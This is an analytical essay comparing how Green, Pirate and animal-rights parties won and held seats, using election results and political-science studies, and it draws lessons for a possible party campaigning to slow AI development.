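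The Greens made other compromises in office too. Although the party had roots in the peace movement, its foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, backed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Germany's first combat mission since 1945. Jachnow also blames the party for cutting business taxes and holding down wages. Voters seem to have minded less than activists did, since the Greens gained votes in 2002. Belgium's two Green parties did much worse. They entered government in 1999 with 20 seats and obtained a nuclear phase-out law in early 2003, but kept only four seats in the election that spring. The Belgian parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025.

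The German activists' fear proved justified. After the 2009 election, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats governed with the liberal FDP, and in 2010 they extended the reactors' lives by eight to 14 years. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel reversed course within days, and by the summer parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Eight reactors shut that year, according to DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action*. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won 24% in the state election in Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl lies, and went on to lead the state's government.

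Merkel's government may have acted so quickly because it could return to an existing plan once the politics changed, even though the earlier law had failed to bind it. The final date it set was close to the one implied by the 2000 agreement, and officials and companies had already spent a decade preparing for that date.

The Greens were back in office for the final closures, which the government postponed by three and a half months because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the February 2025 election they lost 33 seats and kept 85, according to *Analysebericht BTW2025* (2025). *25 Thesen und Ueberlegungen zur BTW2025* (Piechotta, 2025), a Green politician's review of the campaign, describes the outgoing coalition as the least popular federal government since 1949. Even so, 11.6% was the party's second-best federal result. The party still defends the nuclear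 phase-out. In April 2026 a co-president of the Green-affiliated Heinrich Böll Foundation argued in the foundation's *Nuclear Phase-out* that Germany would be much worse off economically without it.

### Finland's new reactor

The Finnish Green League reached national office before the German Greens but achieved much less on nuclear power. In 1995 it became the first green party to join a national government, a broad coalition of five parties. In 2002 the Finnish parliament approved a new reactor by 107 votes to 92, and the Greens left the government. The coalition continued because it had a comfortable majority without them.

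Resigning did not hurt the party electorally. In 2003 it won 8% of the vote and 14 seats, its best result up to then. It returned to government in 2007, served in several successive cabinets, and resigned again in 2014 over plans for a different reactor. At its 2022 conference the party reversed its position and endorsed nuclear power as part of the answer to climate change. The reactor approved in 2002 began regular production on 16 April 2023, one day after Germany closed its last three reactors.

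The German Greens were in a stronger position than the Finnish Greens because the SPD would have lost its majority without them and already agreed with them about nuclear power. The Finnish Greens could threaten to leave the government, but the other parties could govern without them. An AI-restraint party with a handful of seats would probably be in the Finnish Greens' position more often than the German Greens'.

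### What carried the Greens

Finland also shows that an accident alone is not enough to stop new reactors. Chernobyl's fallout reached it as well, and sixteen years later its parliament voted for another reactor. Chernobyl's effect is easier to see in Sweden, where the Greens did best in 1988 in the most contaminated areas. Accidents seem to help most when a party already exists to benefit. In Germany, the campaign at Wyhl was six years old at the time of Three Mile Island, and the Greens had been in the Bundestag for three years when Chernobyl exploded.

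AI might have its own Chernobyl, a frightening accident plainly caused by an advanced system, but a party can't plan for one. A reactor accident also releases radioactive material that people can measure in milk, whereas experts might argue for months about whether an AI system or its users caused a disaster. And some campaigners fear an accident so large that nobody could respond afterwards, which would make waiting for a warning a poor strategy.

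The movement behind the Greens was dense partly because people near each proposed reactor site had their own reasons to organise and already knew one another. Data centres are the nearest equivalent for AI, and local opponents of one might make good recruits. But a company that loses one site can train the same model somewhere else, possibly abroad, so a local victory achieves less than it did at Wyhl. The Greens could also draw on older peace and student movements, and an AI-restraint party would similarly have to recruit from existing causes.

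Most of the successful Green parties offered much more than environmental policy. In later work Kitschelt grouped them with other "left-libertarian" parties, which share the left's commitment to equality but distrust bureaucracy. On this account, Greens did well where social democrats had governed for years and disappointed their own supporters, as in West Germany, and where no similar party had already claimed those voters. In Denmark and Norway one had, and the Greens got nowhere for decades in spite of proportional elections and a public that cared about the environment. Redding and Viterna (1999), in *Political Demands, Political Opportunities*, found that a strong left and proportional representation tended to work together in helping such parties succeed. (The voting rules mattered in Britain and New Zealand too, where first-past-the-post long kept the Greens out of parliament.)

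Conservative environmentalists founded Germany's Ecological Democratic Party after breaking with the Greens. The party shared much of the Greens' concern for nature but not their left-wing politics, and it never won more than 0.4% of the vote in a federal election between 1990 and 2013. The comparison is imperfect, because the Greens were already established and the smaller party had less money and fewer well-known figures. Still, it suggests that concern for the environment attracted only some of the Greens' voters, and that the rest of their programme attracted many others.

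This is a problem for a party that hopes to stay outside the left-right contest. If it adds a broad left-wing programme, it will compete with the Greens, who now fill the space that was empty in 1980, and it will lose conservatives who want AI slowed. Without one, it may end up like the Ecological Democrats. The German movement also learned to say what should replace nuclear power. Renewable energy was not high on its agenda at first, but in 2000 a law to subsidise it passed with hardly any opposition, while the nuclear phase-out met fierce resistance. An AI-restraint party would also need to say what people would get instead.

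The Greens' voters were also unusually young and well educated. Until the mid-1990s most were under 36, compared with about a third of the electorate, and about half had the school certificate needed for university, twice the national share. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart explained this by "postmaterialism", the theory that people who grow up in prosperity care less about income and security and more about the quality of life. The theory fits Green parties' results only loosely. In the mid-1980s the Netherlands had the highest share of postmaterialists in Europe but no successful Green party, and Belgium and Britain had equal shares but very different Green results.

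Education may matter more than values here, and AI restraint could appeal to some of the same people, though their interests differ. Many Green voters worked in schools, hospitals and public offices, where slower industrial growth posed little direct threat to their jobs. Educated voters today are among the people whose work AI can most easily do, which gives them a reason to want limits, but many also use it every day. Young voters can stay loyal for a long time. About 70% of German Green voters were under 35 in 1980, but only 27.5% were by 2005, largely because the party kept its early supporters as they aged.

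### Fifty years

The last column of this table applies the German timetable to an imaginary party founded in 2027.

| Step | Germany | Same pace from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign begins at Wyhl | 1973 | – |
| Activists found the party | 1980 | 2027 |
| First seats in the national parliament | 1983 | 2030 |
| Utilities stop starting new reactors | 1986 | 2033 |
| Party enters national government | 1998 | 2045 |
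| Phase-out becomes law | 2002 | 2049 |
| Conservatives commit to the phase-out | 2011 | 2058 |
| Last reactors close | 2023 | 2070 |

Many campaigners for AI restraint expect dangerous systems within a few years. If they are right, even the party's first term in parliament might come too late, and a law passed in 2049 would be useless.

The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because closing existing reactors was the slowest part, whereas AI restraint mainly means not building the next, more powerful system. The nearest equivalent in Germany is the end of new reactor projects after about 1986, six years after the Greens were founded and long before they held national office. But Chernobyl and the movement's delaying tactics contributed heavily to that, and it is hard to say how much the Greens' seats added.

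Kolb expected movements to do better at keeping nuclear power out of a country than at getting rid of it, because abandoning it means writing off what the state and companies have already spent. His results confirmed that the viability of a movement's goal affected how much it achieved. AI restraint falls somewhere in between, because the companies, chips and data centres that would produce the most dangerous systems already exist, though the systems themselves may not.

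Green parties elsewhere also took a long time to enter government. After winning their first seats, the Belgian Greens waited 18 years, the Finns 12 and the Italians nine. The French Greens entered both parliament and government in 1997, 13 years after their founding, through an electoral pact with the Socialists. A new party could try to shorten the wait with a similar pact if it found a larger party willing to make one.

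Some of the quickest successes against nuclear power did not need a Green party. Austria had finished building its first reactor, at Zwentendorf, when voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum, eight years before the country elected a Green MP. Denmark's parliament, which had no Green members, dropped nuclear power from its plans in 1985. Campaigners who think they have only a few years might reasonably prioritize a referendum, or pressure on parties already in parliament, over founding a new party.

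## Why did most Pirate parties rise fast and fade?

Rick Falkvinge launched the Swedish Pirate Party's website on 1 January 2006 to collect signatures for a party that would legalise file-sharing, the free exchange of music and films between private users. Three and a half years later, in the European election of June 2009, the party won 7.1% of the Swedish vote and entered the European Parliament. The German Greens had needed longer than that just to get from their first protests to founding a party. But in Sweden's national election of September 2010, fifteen months after the European election, the Pirate Party won only 0.65%.

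Activists copied the first Pirate party in more than 50 countries, according to *All on the Same Boat?* (Otjes, 2019). Only the parties in Iceland, Czechia and Luxembourg have won seats in a national parliament.

| Country | Election | Vote share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2006 national | 0.6% | 0 |
| | 2009 European | 7.1% | 1, later 2 |
| | 2010 national | 0.65% | 0 |
| | 2014 European | 2.2% | 0 |
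| | 2014 national | 0.4% | 0 |
| | 2018 national | 0.1% | 0 |
| Germany | 2009 federal | 2.0% | 0 |
| | 2011 Berlin | 8.9% | 15 |
| | 2012 Saarland | 7.4% | 4 |
| | 2012 Schleswig-Holstein | 8.2% | 6 |
| | 2012 North Rhine-Westphalia | 7.8% | 20 |
| | 2013 federal | 2.2% | 0 |
| | 2014 European | 1.4% | 1 |
| | 2017 federal | 0.4% | 0 |
| Iceland | 2013 national | 5.1% | 3 |
| | 2016 national | 14.5% | 10 |
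| | 2017 national | 9.2% | 6 |
| | 2021 national | 8.6% | 6 |
| | 2024 national | 3.0% | 0 |
| Czechia | 2010 national | 0.8% | 0 |
| | 2013 national | 2.7% | 0 |
| | 2017 national | 10.8% | 22 |
| | 2021 national | 15.6% (in an alliance) | 4 of the alliance's 37 |
| | 2025 national | 9.0% | 18 |

### A trial and an easy election

Falkvinge wanted to frighten other parties at least as much as to replace them. He told a Swedish magazine that politicians only understand an issue when it becomes personal, and that the way to make it personal is to threaten their jobs. For two years the threat was not credible. Erlingsson and Persson (2010), in *Utmanarna* ("The Contenders"), list three events that probably changed this. In the first half of 2008, Swedes argued over a law that let FRA, the signals intelligence agency, monitor cross-border communications. In February 2009, parliament approved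 a law, based on an EU directive, that helped copyright holders identify people who shared files. In April, a court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay, then the world's best-known file-sharing site, and sentenced each to a year in prison. Within weeks, a survey put the Pirate Party at 5.1%, above the 4% it needed for a seat in the European Parliament, according to Associated Press' *Poll* (2009).

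The timing was lucky, because small parties do unusually well in European elections. Oscarsson and Holmberg (2011), in *Svenska europaval*, found that 46% of Swedish voters in 2009 chose their party in the last week, compared with 33% at the 2006 national election. Turnout in 2009 was only 45.5%. In 2004 another new party, the Eurosceptic June List, won 14.5% with almost no organisation, then got 0.5% at the next national election.

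Lower turnout also inflated the Pirates' 7.1% share, which came from 225,915 votes. If all those voters had supported the party again in 2010, when about six million Swedes voted, it would have won roughly 3.8%, still below the 4% threshold. It actually received about a sixth as many votes as before. Falkvinge's explanation was that the other parties had refused to debate the issue, according to *What Sunk the Pirate Party?* (Geeks are Sexy, 2010).

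The German party rose later, through state elections. It won 0.9% at the 2009 European election, enough for public funding, according to Out-Law News' *Swedish anti-copyright Pirate Party wins EU Parliament seat*. In September 2011 it won 130,105 votes in Berlin, and by the following May it had 45 members in four state parliaments. The Greens had taken the same route into the Bundestag, but the Pirates won only 2.2% at the 2013 federal election and had lost every state seat by 2017.

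### Were the voters protesting?

People may vote for a new party because they support its policies or because they are fed up with the other parties. Founders need to know which, since a protest vote is weak evidence of demand for their policy.

Erlingsson and Persson tested both explanations for the 2009 result in a 2011 article. According to Otjes, they found that voters' attitudes to internet piracy were an important predictor of a Pirate vote, and found no sign that distrust of politics drove it. Demker's *Sailing Along New Cleavages* (2013) also rejects the view that the party was a populist protest, and describes it as having its own values, centred on civil liberties and open access to culture. The exit poll supports the same conclusion. Pirate voters put the freedom to share files far ahead of other issues, and the party took 19% of voters under 30, according to The Local, an English-language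 news site in Sweden.

Other evidence is less clear. The head of the polling institute Sifo told The Local that the party had picked up protest votes from left and right but had mainly mobilised people who don't usually vote. In the official election survey, Statistics Sweden's *The voters about reasons for their party choice in the European Parliament*, only 59% of Pirate voters gave the party's policy at EU level as a reason for their choice, the lowest figure for any party that year, compared with 74% of all voters. This is weak evidence that they didn't vote on the party's issue, because someone angry about a Swedish surveillance law could have voted Pirate entirely for that reason without caring about EU policy. By 2014, when most of the party's voters had left, the figure was 81% among those who remained.

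Otjes re-examined the Pirate vote using six surveys covering 11 countries and 43,786 respondents. Being young was the best predictor of voting Pirate, followed by distrust of politics and then support for privacy or civil liberties. In two of the Europe-wide surveys, the least trusting voters were more than ten times as likely to vote Pirate as the most trusting. A separate analysis of Sweden in 2009 found a strong effect of distrust and no effect of libertarian attitudes, which seems to contradict Erlingsson and Persson. But that survey had no good measure of libertarian attitudes, and Otjes grants that a question about piracy itself may capture these voters' motives better than questions about police or privacy. Issue voting is probably the better explanation for Sweden in 2009. Elsewhere, and in later elections, the Pirates depended much more on people who distrusted politicians.

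An AI-restraint party should expect a similar mix of voters, and surveys that ask only about "technology" or "regulation" in general could easily miss those who support it for its position on AI.

### Where the votes went

The simplest explanation for the decline, and one that fits Sweden well, is that the anger passed. By September 2010 the trial was old news and the election was about who would govern. The grievance was also shrinking, because legal streaming services such as Sweden's Spotify gave people most of what they had wanted from file-sharing. Concern about AI is unlikely to fade in the same way, since it is hard to imagine a product that would make people stop worrying about more powerful systems.

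Germany does not fit this explanation well. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American mass surveillance, which covered millions of Germans. This was a very favorable event for a party devoted to privacy, and it came three months before a federal election, but the Pirates gained only 0.2 percentage points on their 2009 result. The second trigger did not fix whatever had gone wrong with the party by then. This case is more worrying than Sweden's for campaigners who expect an AI accident to bring them votes.

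There is less evidence that larger parties caused the Pirates' decline by adopting their demands, a strategy political scientists call accommodation. Sympathetic voters did have other choices. *More voices in the EP for digital rights* (2009), published by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, counted the Greens among the parties that supported the network's cause, and the Swedish Greens nearly doubled their vote that year. But the laws that had angered Pirate voters stayed in force, and Falkvinge complained in 2010 that his rivals ignored the subject. Ignoring a small party's issue can damage the party as much as adopting it, and requires no concessions from its rivals.

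Otjes suggests that the Pirates lost distrustful voters to the radical right. The dates fit, since the Sweden Democrats entered the Swedish parliament in 2010 and the Alternative for Germany first ran in 2013. But many young people who wanted the state off the internet would have found little to like in either party, so this can't be the whole explanation. Otjes also wondered whether the Pirates had come too early and would do better as people who grew up online became a larger part of the electorate. That group's share has since grown, but neither the Swedish nor the German Pirate party has recovered.

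The Pirates also quarrelled, and in Germany they did so in public and partly by design. The German party practised "liquid democracy", in which members vote online on each question or lend their vote to someone they trust. *From Breakthrough to Breakdown?* (Kies and Dumont, 2026), a study of Luxembourg's Pirates, reviews earlier research which found that such methods drew people in but later produced tension and dissatisfaction. In both Germany and Sweden, members disagreed over what the party was for. In Germany, the *Kernis* wanted to keep to the core digital issues, while the *Vollis* wanted a full programme. Bernd Schlömer, who led the German party in 2012 and 2013, later joined the liberal FDP and won a seat in Berlin for it.

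The dispute was hard to settle because the core issues did not imply any particular view on taxes or pensions. Free file-sharing could appeal both to a supporter of free markets who opposed monopolies and to a syndicalist who rejected markets. Every new position therefore risked losing people who had joined for the old ones. An AI-restraint party with supporters on both left and right would run the same risk. But staying narrow did not protect a party either. The Swedish party that collapsed in 2010 was much narrower than the Berlin Pirates, who had already broadened by 2011, when they campaigned for free public transport and won their party's best result in any German state.

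### Does thin organisation explain it?

Nicole Bolleyer's *New Parties in Old Party Systems* (2013), the best-known account of why some new parties last, covers 17 democracies. It distinguishes parties rooted in an existing group, such as a union, a church or a protest movement, from "entrepreneurial" parties, which a few individuals start without such ties. Rooted parties are more likely to survive. Their members were loyal to the group before the party won anything, and they tend to stay when it loses. Founders of entrepreneurial parties may also be reluctant to build local branches and share power with them, especially if their own fame wins the votes.

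Luxembourg's Pirate Party is close to a textbook case of this rise and decline. Two students founded it in 2009, and it entered parliament in 2018 with two seats and won a third in 2023. Kies and Dumont describe a party with a flat structure in its statutes but with real power held by two well-known members of parliament. It qualified for public funding in 2013, so it had little reason to recruit, and by 2023 it had only about 650 members. The following year, a scandal over money and a fight between the two leaders split the party, and its poll ratings have barely recovered. Public funding seems to have let the founders do without a national organisation, whereas it had helped the German Greens build one.

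But organisation doesn't neatly separate the Pirate parties that lasted from those that failed. The Czech party, like Luxembourg's, did not grow out of an earlier movement. It had 1,149 members in 2026 and 16 of its own MPs in the lower house. The German party had more than 4,000 members and no seats at national, state or European level. Iceland's reported over 5,000 members in 2023, in a country of under 400,000 people, and lost every seat a year later. Membership is a crude measure, since joining a Pirate party often took only a few clicks. The Czechs' 279 local councillors may be a better sign of how well their party is organised.

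### Why Iceland and Czechia lasted longer

Iceland's Pirates started with an advantage that the Swedish and German parties lacked. The party formed in November 2012 around Birgitta Jónsdóttir, a sitting member of parliament who had been elected for a party that came out of the protests after the 2008 banking crash. Five months later the Pirates won three seats. They also needed few votes to win seats. In 2021 they won six with 17,233 votes.

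Lasting public anger also helped the Icelandic Pirates. Years of austerity followed the crash, a new government dropped a constitution that citizens had helped to draft, and a scandal and mass protests forced an early election in 2016, at which the Pirates won ten of the 63 seats. In Otjes' analysis of Iceland's 2013 election survey, support for direct democracy strongly predicted a Pirate vote. Once he controlled for it, libertarian attitudes no longer had a clear effect. Most Icelandic Pirate voters probably cared more about cleaner politics than file-sharing, so the party did not suffer when file-sharing stopped being an important issue.

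Voters who support a party because it promises cleaner politics can switch to another challenger. In Iceland's November 2024 election, the Pirates fell to 3% and lost all six of their seats, while the People's Party and the Centre Party, both critical of the political establishment, gained nine seats between them. The Pirates had spent eleven years in parliament without ever joining the national government.

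The Czech Pirates won 0.8% of the vote in 2010 and 2.7% in 2013, then became the third-largest party in 2017 after a campaign largely about corruption and open government. Their alliance with the Mayors, a party of local politicians, in the 2021 election shows the risk of relying on a pact to enter parliament. The alliance won 37 seats, but the Pirates got only four, down from 22, because Czech voters can mark individual candidates on a list and they moved many of the Mayors' candidates up.

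Even so, the Pirates joined the new government, and their leader, Ivan Bartoš, became minister for regional development and digitalisation. In 2024 the prime minister dismissed him after the botched launch of an online system for building permits, which was embarrassing for a party with many members from IT. The Pirates left the coalition and did badly in the regional elections, and their leadership resigned. A year later, under Zdeněk Hřib, a former mayor of Prague, they won 504,537 votes and 18 seats. They could survive a bad term in office because they had a base in the capital and a programme that no longer depended on internet issues.

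The Czech and Icelandic Pirates stayed in parliament largely by becoming parties of honest government, with digital rights as one of several interests. An AI-restraint party could try to survive the same way, but it would then struggle to claim that its voters had elected it to slow AI.

### What did they win?

The Pirates' most famous victory is the defeat of ACTA, the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty that would have tightened copyright enforcement across borders. The European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39. Two of the roughly 750 members were Pirates, so their votes did not change the outcome. Tens of thousands of people had marched against the treaty the previous winter, in protests that began in Poland, where the Pirate Party was negligible.

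Germany offers a better case for giving the party some credit. The government put off signing ACTA in February 2012, five months after the Pirates had entered the Berlin parliament and with two more state elections due by May. Larger parties had good reason to fear losing young voters. The delay fits Falkvinge's theory, but the marches alone might have been enough to change the government's mind, and there is no way to know what it would have done without the Pirates.

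A single seat in the European Parliament gave the German Pirates surprising but limited influence over copyright policy. Julia Reda won the seat in 2014, when the party took 1.4% of the German vote, and joined the Green group. The Parliament chose Reda to draft its 2015 report on copyright reform, a job that a member outside the groups would have had little chance of getting. Four years later, Reda led the opposition to a directive that made large platforms liable for what their users upload, but the Parliament passed it by 348 to 274.

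The Pirates have a weaker record on surveillance. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU law that required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications, but the cases were brought by an Irish campaign group and Austrian claimants. Helsingin Sanomat Foundation's *European Pirate Parties and the Politics of Communication* (2015) credits the Pirates with setting the agenda of digital-rights debates in many European countries. That seems plausible, though it is a judgement about their influence, not a measurement.

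ACTA's defeat is also less encouraging for campaigners for AI restraint than it first appears. The Pirates and their allies needed only one parliament to reject a treaty, while AI restraint requires many governments to agree to one and then enforce it against companies that oppose it.

### A party of AI engineers in Japan

Japan's recent elections suggest that there is still an opening for technology parties, more than a decade after the Pirates' rise. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and came fifth out of 56 candidates. In May 2025 he founded Team Mirai ("Team Future"), which won a seat in the upper house that summer. In February 2026 it received nearly four million votes and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy*. It won all 11 in the part of the house elected by proportional representation.

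Team Mirai is friendly to AI and uses it constantly. An AI interviewer asks voters about policy and lets them argue with the party's positions, and another tool collected more than 6,000 suggestions for the manifesto. The party doesn't place itself on the left or the right, and it did especially well among voters with no party. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who interviewed Anno, clearly admire the project, and their account is favorable, but the party did win seats within a year of its founding.

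The most useful detail for AI restraint is that Team Mirai, a new party, grew while opposing a popular tax cut. The major parties promised to cut the national sales tax, but Team Mirai wanted to keep it and help families in other ways. An AI-restraint party would also have to ask people to give up a benefit now for the sake of something later, and Team Mirai's growth is modest evidence that voters will listen.

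Support for Team Mirai is not evidence that voters want AI slowed. The party's slogan promises a country where people can believe the future is bright, and its supporters may be among the least likely to vote for a pause. The larger parties it has influenced have also had to concede little. The ruling Liberal Democrats agreed to use its software for explaining bills and tracking political money, which required no change in their policies. A government that wants a strong AI industry would respond very differently to a demand to halt the training of the most powerful systems.

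The Swedish Pirates failed to keep their seats, and Team Mirai has not yet had to defend its lower-house seats. It had about 2,600 members in February 2026 and depends heavily on its founder, Anno. But it has about $5 million in public funding, up from $1 million after it won its first seat. Anno spent the earlier money on hiring engineers.

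## How have animal-rights parties held seats with so few votes?

The Dutch Party for the Animals has never won 4% of the vote at a national election, yet it has held seats in the lower house continuously since November 2006. No Pirate party has lasted that long in a national parliament. The low Dutch threshold helped the party get in but doesn't explain why it stayed, since two pensioners' parties entered the same parliament in 1994 and were out after the next election.

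### The first two seats

Marianne Thieme, who worked for an anti-fur campaign group, founded the party in October 2002 with Ton Dekker and Lieke Keller. It ran in a national election three months later and won no seats. It was better prepared in 2006, when a wealthy supporter, Nicolaas Pierson, helped pay for the campaign, and well-known writers such as Maarten 't Hart and Jan Wolkers showed their support by taking unwinnable places at the bottom of the party's list.

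Thieme accepted that the larger parties had good intentions on animal welfare but complained, in a passage that Otjes translates, that animals were "a side dish on their political menu". She wanted a competitor in parliament to remind these parties of their duties every day.

| Election | Votes (rounded) | Share | Seats (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 48,000 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2006 | 180,000 | 1.8% | 2 |
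| 2010 | 122,000 | 1.3% | 2 |
| 2012 | 182,000 | 1.9% | 2 |
| 2017 | 335,000 | 3.2% | 5 |
| 2021 | 400,000 | 3.8% | 6 |
| 2023 | 235,000 | 2.3% | 3 |
| 2025 | 219,000 | 2.1% | 3 |

The Dutch Party for the Animals was lucky to keep both its seats in 2010 after losing a third of its votes. It kept them because its vote had been worth about 2.7 seats in 2006 and was still worth just under two. With a 2% threshold like Denmark's, it would have won no seats in any of its first four elections.

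The Party for the Animals had its best years after 2017, when the Dutch Labour Party fell from 38 seats to nine and many left-wing voters were looking for another party. In September 2023, two months before an election, the Party for the Animals' board tried to drop its leader, Esther Ouwehand, and then resigned when the candidates sided with her. Labour and GreenLeft also ran a joint list that year, which gave left-wing voters a reason to back a larger group. The Party for the Animals fell from six seats to three, and kept all three in October 2025.

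### What a handful of members can do

Any member of the Dutch lower house can put written questions to a minister, who is supposed to answer within three weeks. The Party for the Animals says it asks many such questions to raise matters that would otherwise stay off the agenda. Other tools require support from other parties. A member needs the backing of 30 colleagues to get even a low-priority debate, and a motion needs a majority to pass and, even then, does not bind the government.

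Thieme closed her speeches, whatever the subject, by saying that factory farming must end. This repetition needed no money, and she borrowed the habit from the Roman senator Cato, who kept calling for the destruction of Carthage.

The party came closest to a major victory with Thieme's bill to ban slaughter without stunning, which would have ended an exemption for Jewish and Muslim slaughterhouses. In June 2011 the lower house passed it by 116 votes to 30. Most of the left supported it on animal-welfare grounds. The radical right also supported it, and its leader disliked Muslim customs for reasons besides animal welfare. Religious groups then campaigned against the bill, and a year later the Senate rejected it by 51 to 21. The government instead reached an agreement with slaughterhouses and religious organisations to limit the practice.

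In 2021 the Party for the Animals got an amendment to the Animals Act through both chambers. It would have stopped farmers from altering or confining animals to suit their housing, which in practice threatened much of Dutch livestock farming. Ministers delayed it, and parliament later replaced it with a version that gives farmers until 2040. The party's *News related to Partij voor de Dieren* lists smaller successes, including a 2024 House vote to end eyestalk ablation, the cutting of a female shrimp's eyestalks to make her breed. The party also announced that year that it had permanently stopped the planned opening of Lelystad Airport to holiday flights, but the next government began considering the opening again.

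*Party Politics for Animal Advocacy*, a report by the research group Animal Ask, found a similar pattern in the five countries where animal parties have won national or regional seats. It rates their influence as positive but moderate. Large policy wins are rare but very valuable, and they tend to come when a legislature happens to be so divided that an animal party can demand concessions. Animal Ask helps animal campaigners choose their strategies, so it has no obvious reason to favor parties over other methods, though it shares the parties' goals.

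### Did the other parties pay more attention?

Otjes tested whether new parties that entered the Dutch parliament between 1948 and 2006 changed what established parties talked about. He measured the percentage of each established party's parliamentary speech that dealt with the newcomer's issue, before and after it arrived, and looked for a break at the election. He also considered what else might have caused each change.

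Many newcomers failed this test. After the Farmers' Party entered parliament in 1963, attention to agriculture fell. Farmers who had fought the police that spring over compulsory levies did more to put agriculture on the agenda than the party ever did. Talk about jobs and benefits increased when the Socialist Party entered in 1994, but it closely followed the unemployment rate, which probably explains the increase. The anti-immigration Centre Party did make a difference. After it won its seat in 1982, the other parties began to discuss immigration much more, even though immigration to the Netherlands had already fallen.

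Otjes concludes that the Party for the Animals drew the whole parliament's attention to agriculture by concentrating on its own subject. He attributes this to the shared agenda of parliamentary debate. Once an issue is on the agenda, every party has to say something about it or let its rivals define the argument. Parties face no such pressure when writing manifestos, and the other parties did not respond to the Party for the Animals at all in theirs.

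The lack of change in the manifestos is weaker evidence against the party's influence than it seems. Thieme had said in 2006 that the manifestos were already fairly good but that parties ignored them once in parliament, so she wanted to change what they did there. A more serious problem is that agriculture is a broad category, and the party's first term coincided with a large outbreak of Q fever, a disease that spread from goat farms and made thousands of people ill. Members would have talked more about livestock in those years even if another party had won the two seats.

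Across all his cases, Otjes found that newcomers drew more attention in parliament when they were larger, better organised and more focused on their own issue. They also drew a greater response when they raised a new subject than when they attacked one established rival. An AI-restraint party would start with focus and a new subject, but not with size. *Is Animal Rights more than the Hobby Horse* distinguishes two ways the animal-rights party might have worked, by persuading others with its framing of the issue or by using its power over the agenda. A party with power only over the agenda can make its opponents talk about an issue but can't control what they say about it.

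Otjes chose the Netherlands because new parties enter parliament so easily there that any influence on their rivals should be visible. The manifestos mostly stayed the same even there, so he doubts that new parties elsewhere change their rivals' manifestos much.

### From animals to everything else

The party has gradually broadened its platform beyond animal welfare. Thieme always rejected the single-issue label, and Otten and Gremmen (2016), in *Political Parties and Environmental Ethics*, describe the party as still putting animal welfare first but basing its other positions on the same worldview. The party now argues that the crises in climate, food, energy and biodiversity are connected, and that economic growth should not be a goal in itself.

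Most of these additions are connected to livestock farming, so voters drawn by animal welfare can see how they relate to that concern. Dutch livestock produce much of the nitrogen pollution that damages nature reserves, intensive farming can spread disease to people, and trade treaties bring in cheap meat and animal feed.

Other subjects are harder to connect to concern for animals. Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen, one of the five members elected in 2017, left the group two years later because she wanted a broader party. In 2025 Thieme herself left the party because it had come to support European rearmament. Like the Pirates' core issues, concern for animals implies no particular view on defence spending, but members of parliament still have to vote on it.

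### Portugal, Germany and Australia

Portugal's PAN (People–Animals–Nature) won its first seat in 2015 with 1.4% of the vote, because the Lisbon district elects many members. It won four seats in 2019 and one in each of the 2022, 2024 and 2025 elections. In 2017 parliament passed a law that PAN had promoted requiring public canteens to offer a vegan meal, and another that stopped treating animals as mere things in the civil code. In 2018 it rejected PAN's bill to abolish bullfighting, which the two largest parties opposed. PAN had most influence under the minority Socialist government elected in 2019, which needed other parties to abstain on its budgets and made concessions in return.

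Germany's animal protection party, the Partei Mensch Umwelt Tierschutz, was founded in 1993 and has never entered the Bundestag. It won about 1% of the vote in February 2025. But European elections in Germany have had no threshold since 2014, and the party has won one seat in each of the three held without one, with between 1.2% and 1.4% of the vote. It would have won none of these seats under a 2% threshold. Its single member can table amendments and question the European Commission but has little power over the result. The Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to caged farming, the change animal campaigners most wanted from it, but it missed that date.

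Australia's Animal Justice Party has won seats only in state parliaments. It entered the upper house of New South Wales in 2015 with 1.8% of first preferences, and in Victoria it benefited from the registered rankings that let small parties pass votes to one another. In 2024 its member in New South Wales, Emma Hurst, got a bill passed banning forced swim tests, in which researchers put small animals in water they can't escape from and time how long they struggle. The Victorian government decided that year to let recreational duck hunting continue, although a parliamentary committee had recommended ending it.

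These parties hold so few seats that a single resignation matters. The Animal Politics Foundation, which supports animal parties around the world, reports that Belgium's DierAnimal won a seat in the Brussels parliament and lost it in 2020 when its only representative left after a conflict and kept the seat. The same year, PAN lost its member of the European Parliament and one of its four national members, and the German party's European member resigned from the party after reports about his past in the extreme-right NPD. The German party's previous European member had also left the party but stayed in parliament. A new party usually has little time to vet its candidates, and if it expects to win only one seat, its voters' representation depends mostly on the candidate at the top of the list.

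### Stay narrow or broaden?

Researchers have studied two ways a niche party can try to grow, which are softening its position and talking about more subjects. Adams, Clark and colleagues (2006) examined softening in *Are Niche Parties Fundamentally Different from Mainstream Parties?*, comparing parties' left-right positions with public opinion and election results in eight Western European democracies between 1976 and 1998. They counted Communist, Green and extreme nationalist parties as niche. Niche parties lost votes when they moved towards the centre, while mainstream parties that did so did not suffer a comparable loss. This is probably because niche-party voters want positions well away from the centre and lose interest when their party moderates.

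The result is imperfect evidence about a party with one new issue. Communist parties compete mainly on economics, and in those years many of them were moderating as their support collapsed, partly because of the end of the Soviet Union. A left-right scale is also a poor measure of whether a party has softened its demands about animals or AI.

Bergman and Flatt examined the other strategy in a 2020 article on issue diversification, measured by how many issues a party emphasises. According to the summary of their results in *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone* (Bergman and Efe 2025), nationalist parties can gain votes by adding issues, whereas Green parties risk losing votes. The explanation is that voters find a nationalist party credible on crime or welfare, but associate Green parties so strongly with the environment that their other promises carry less weight.

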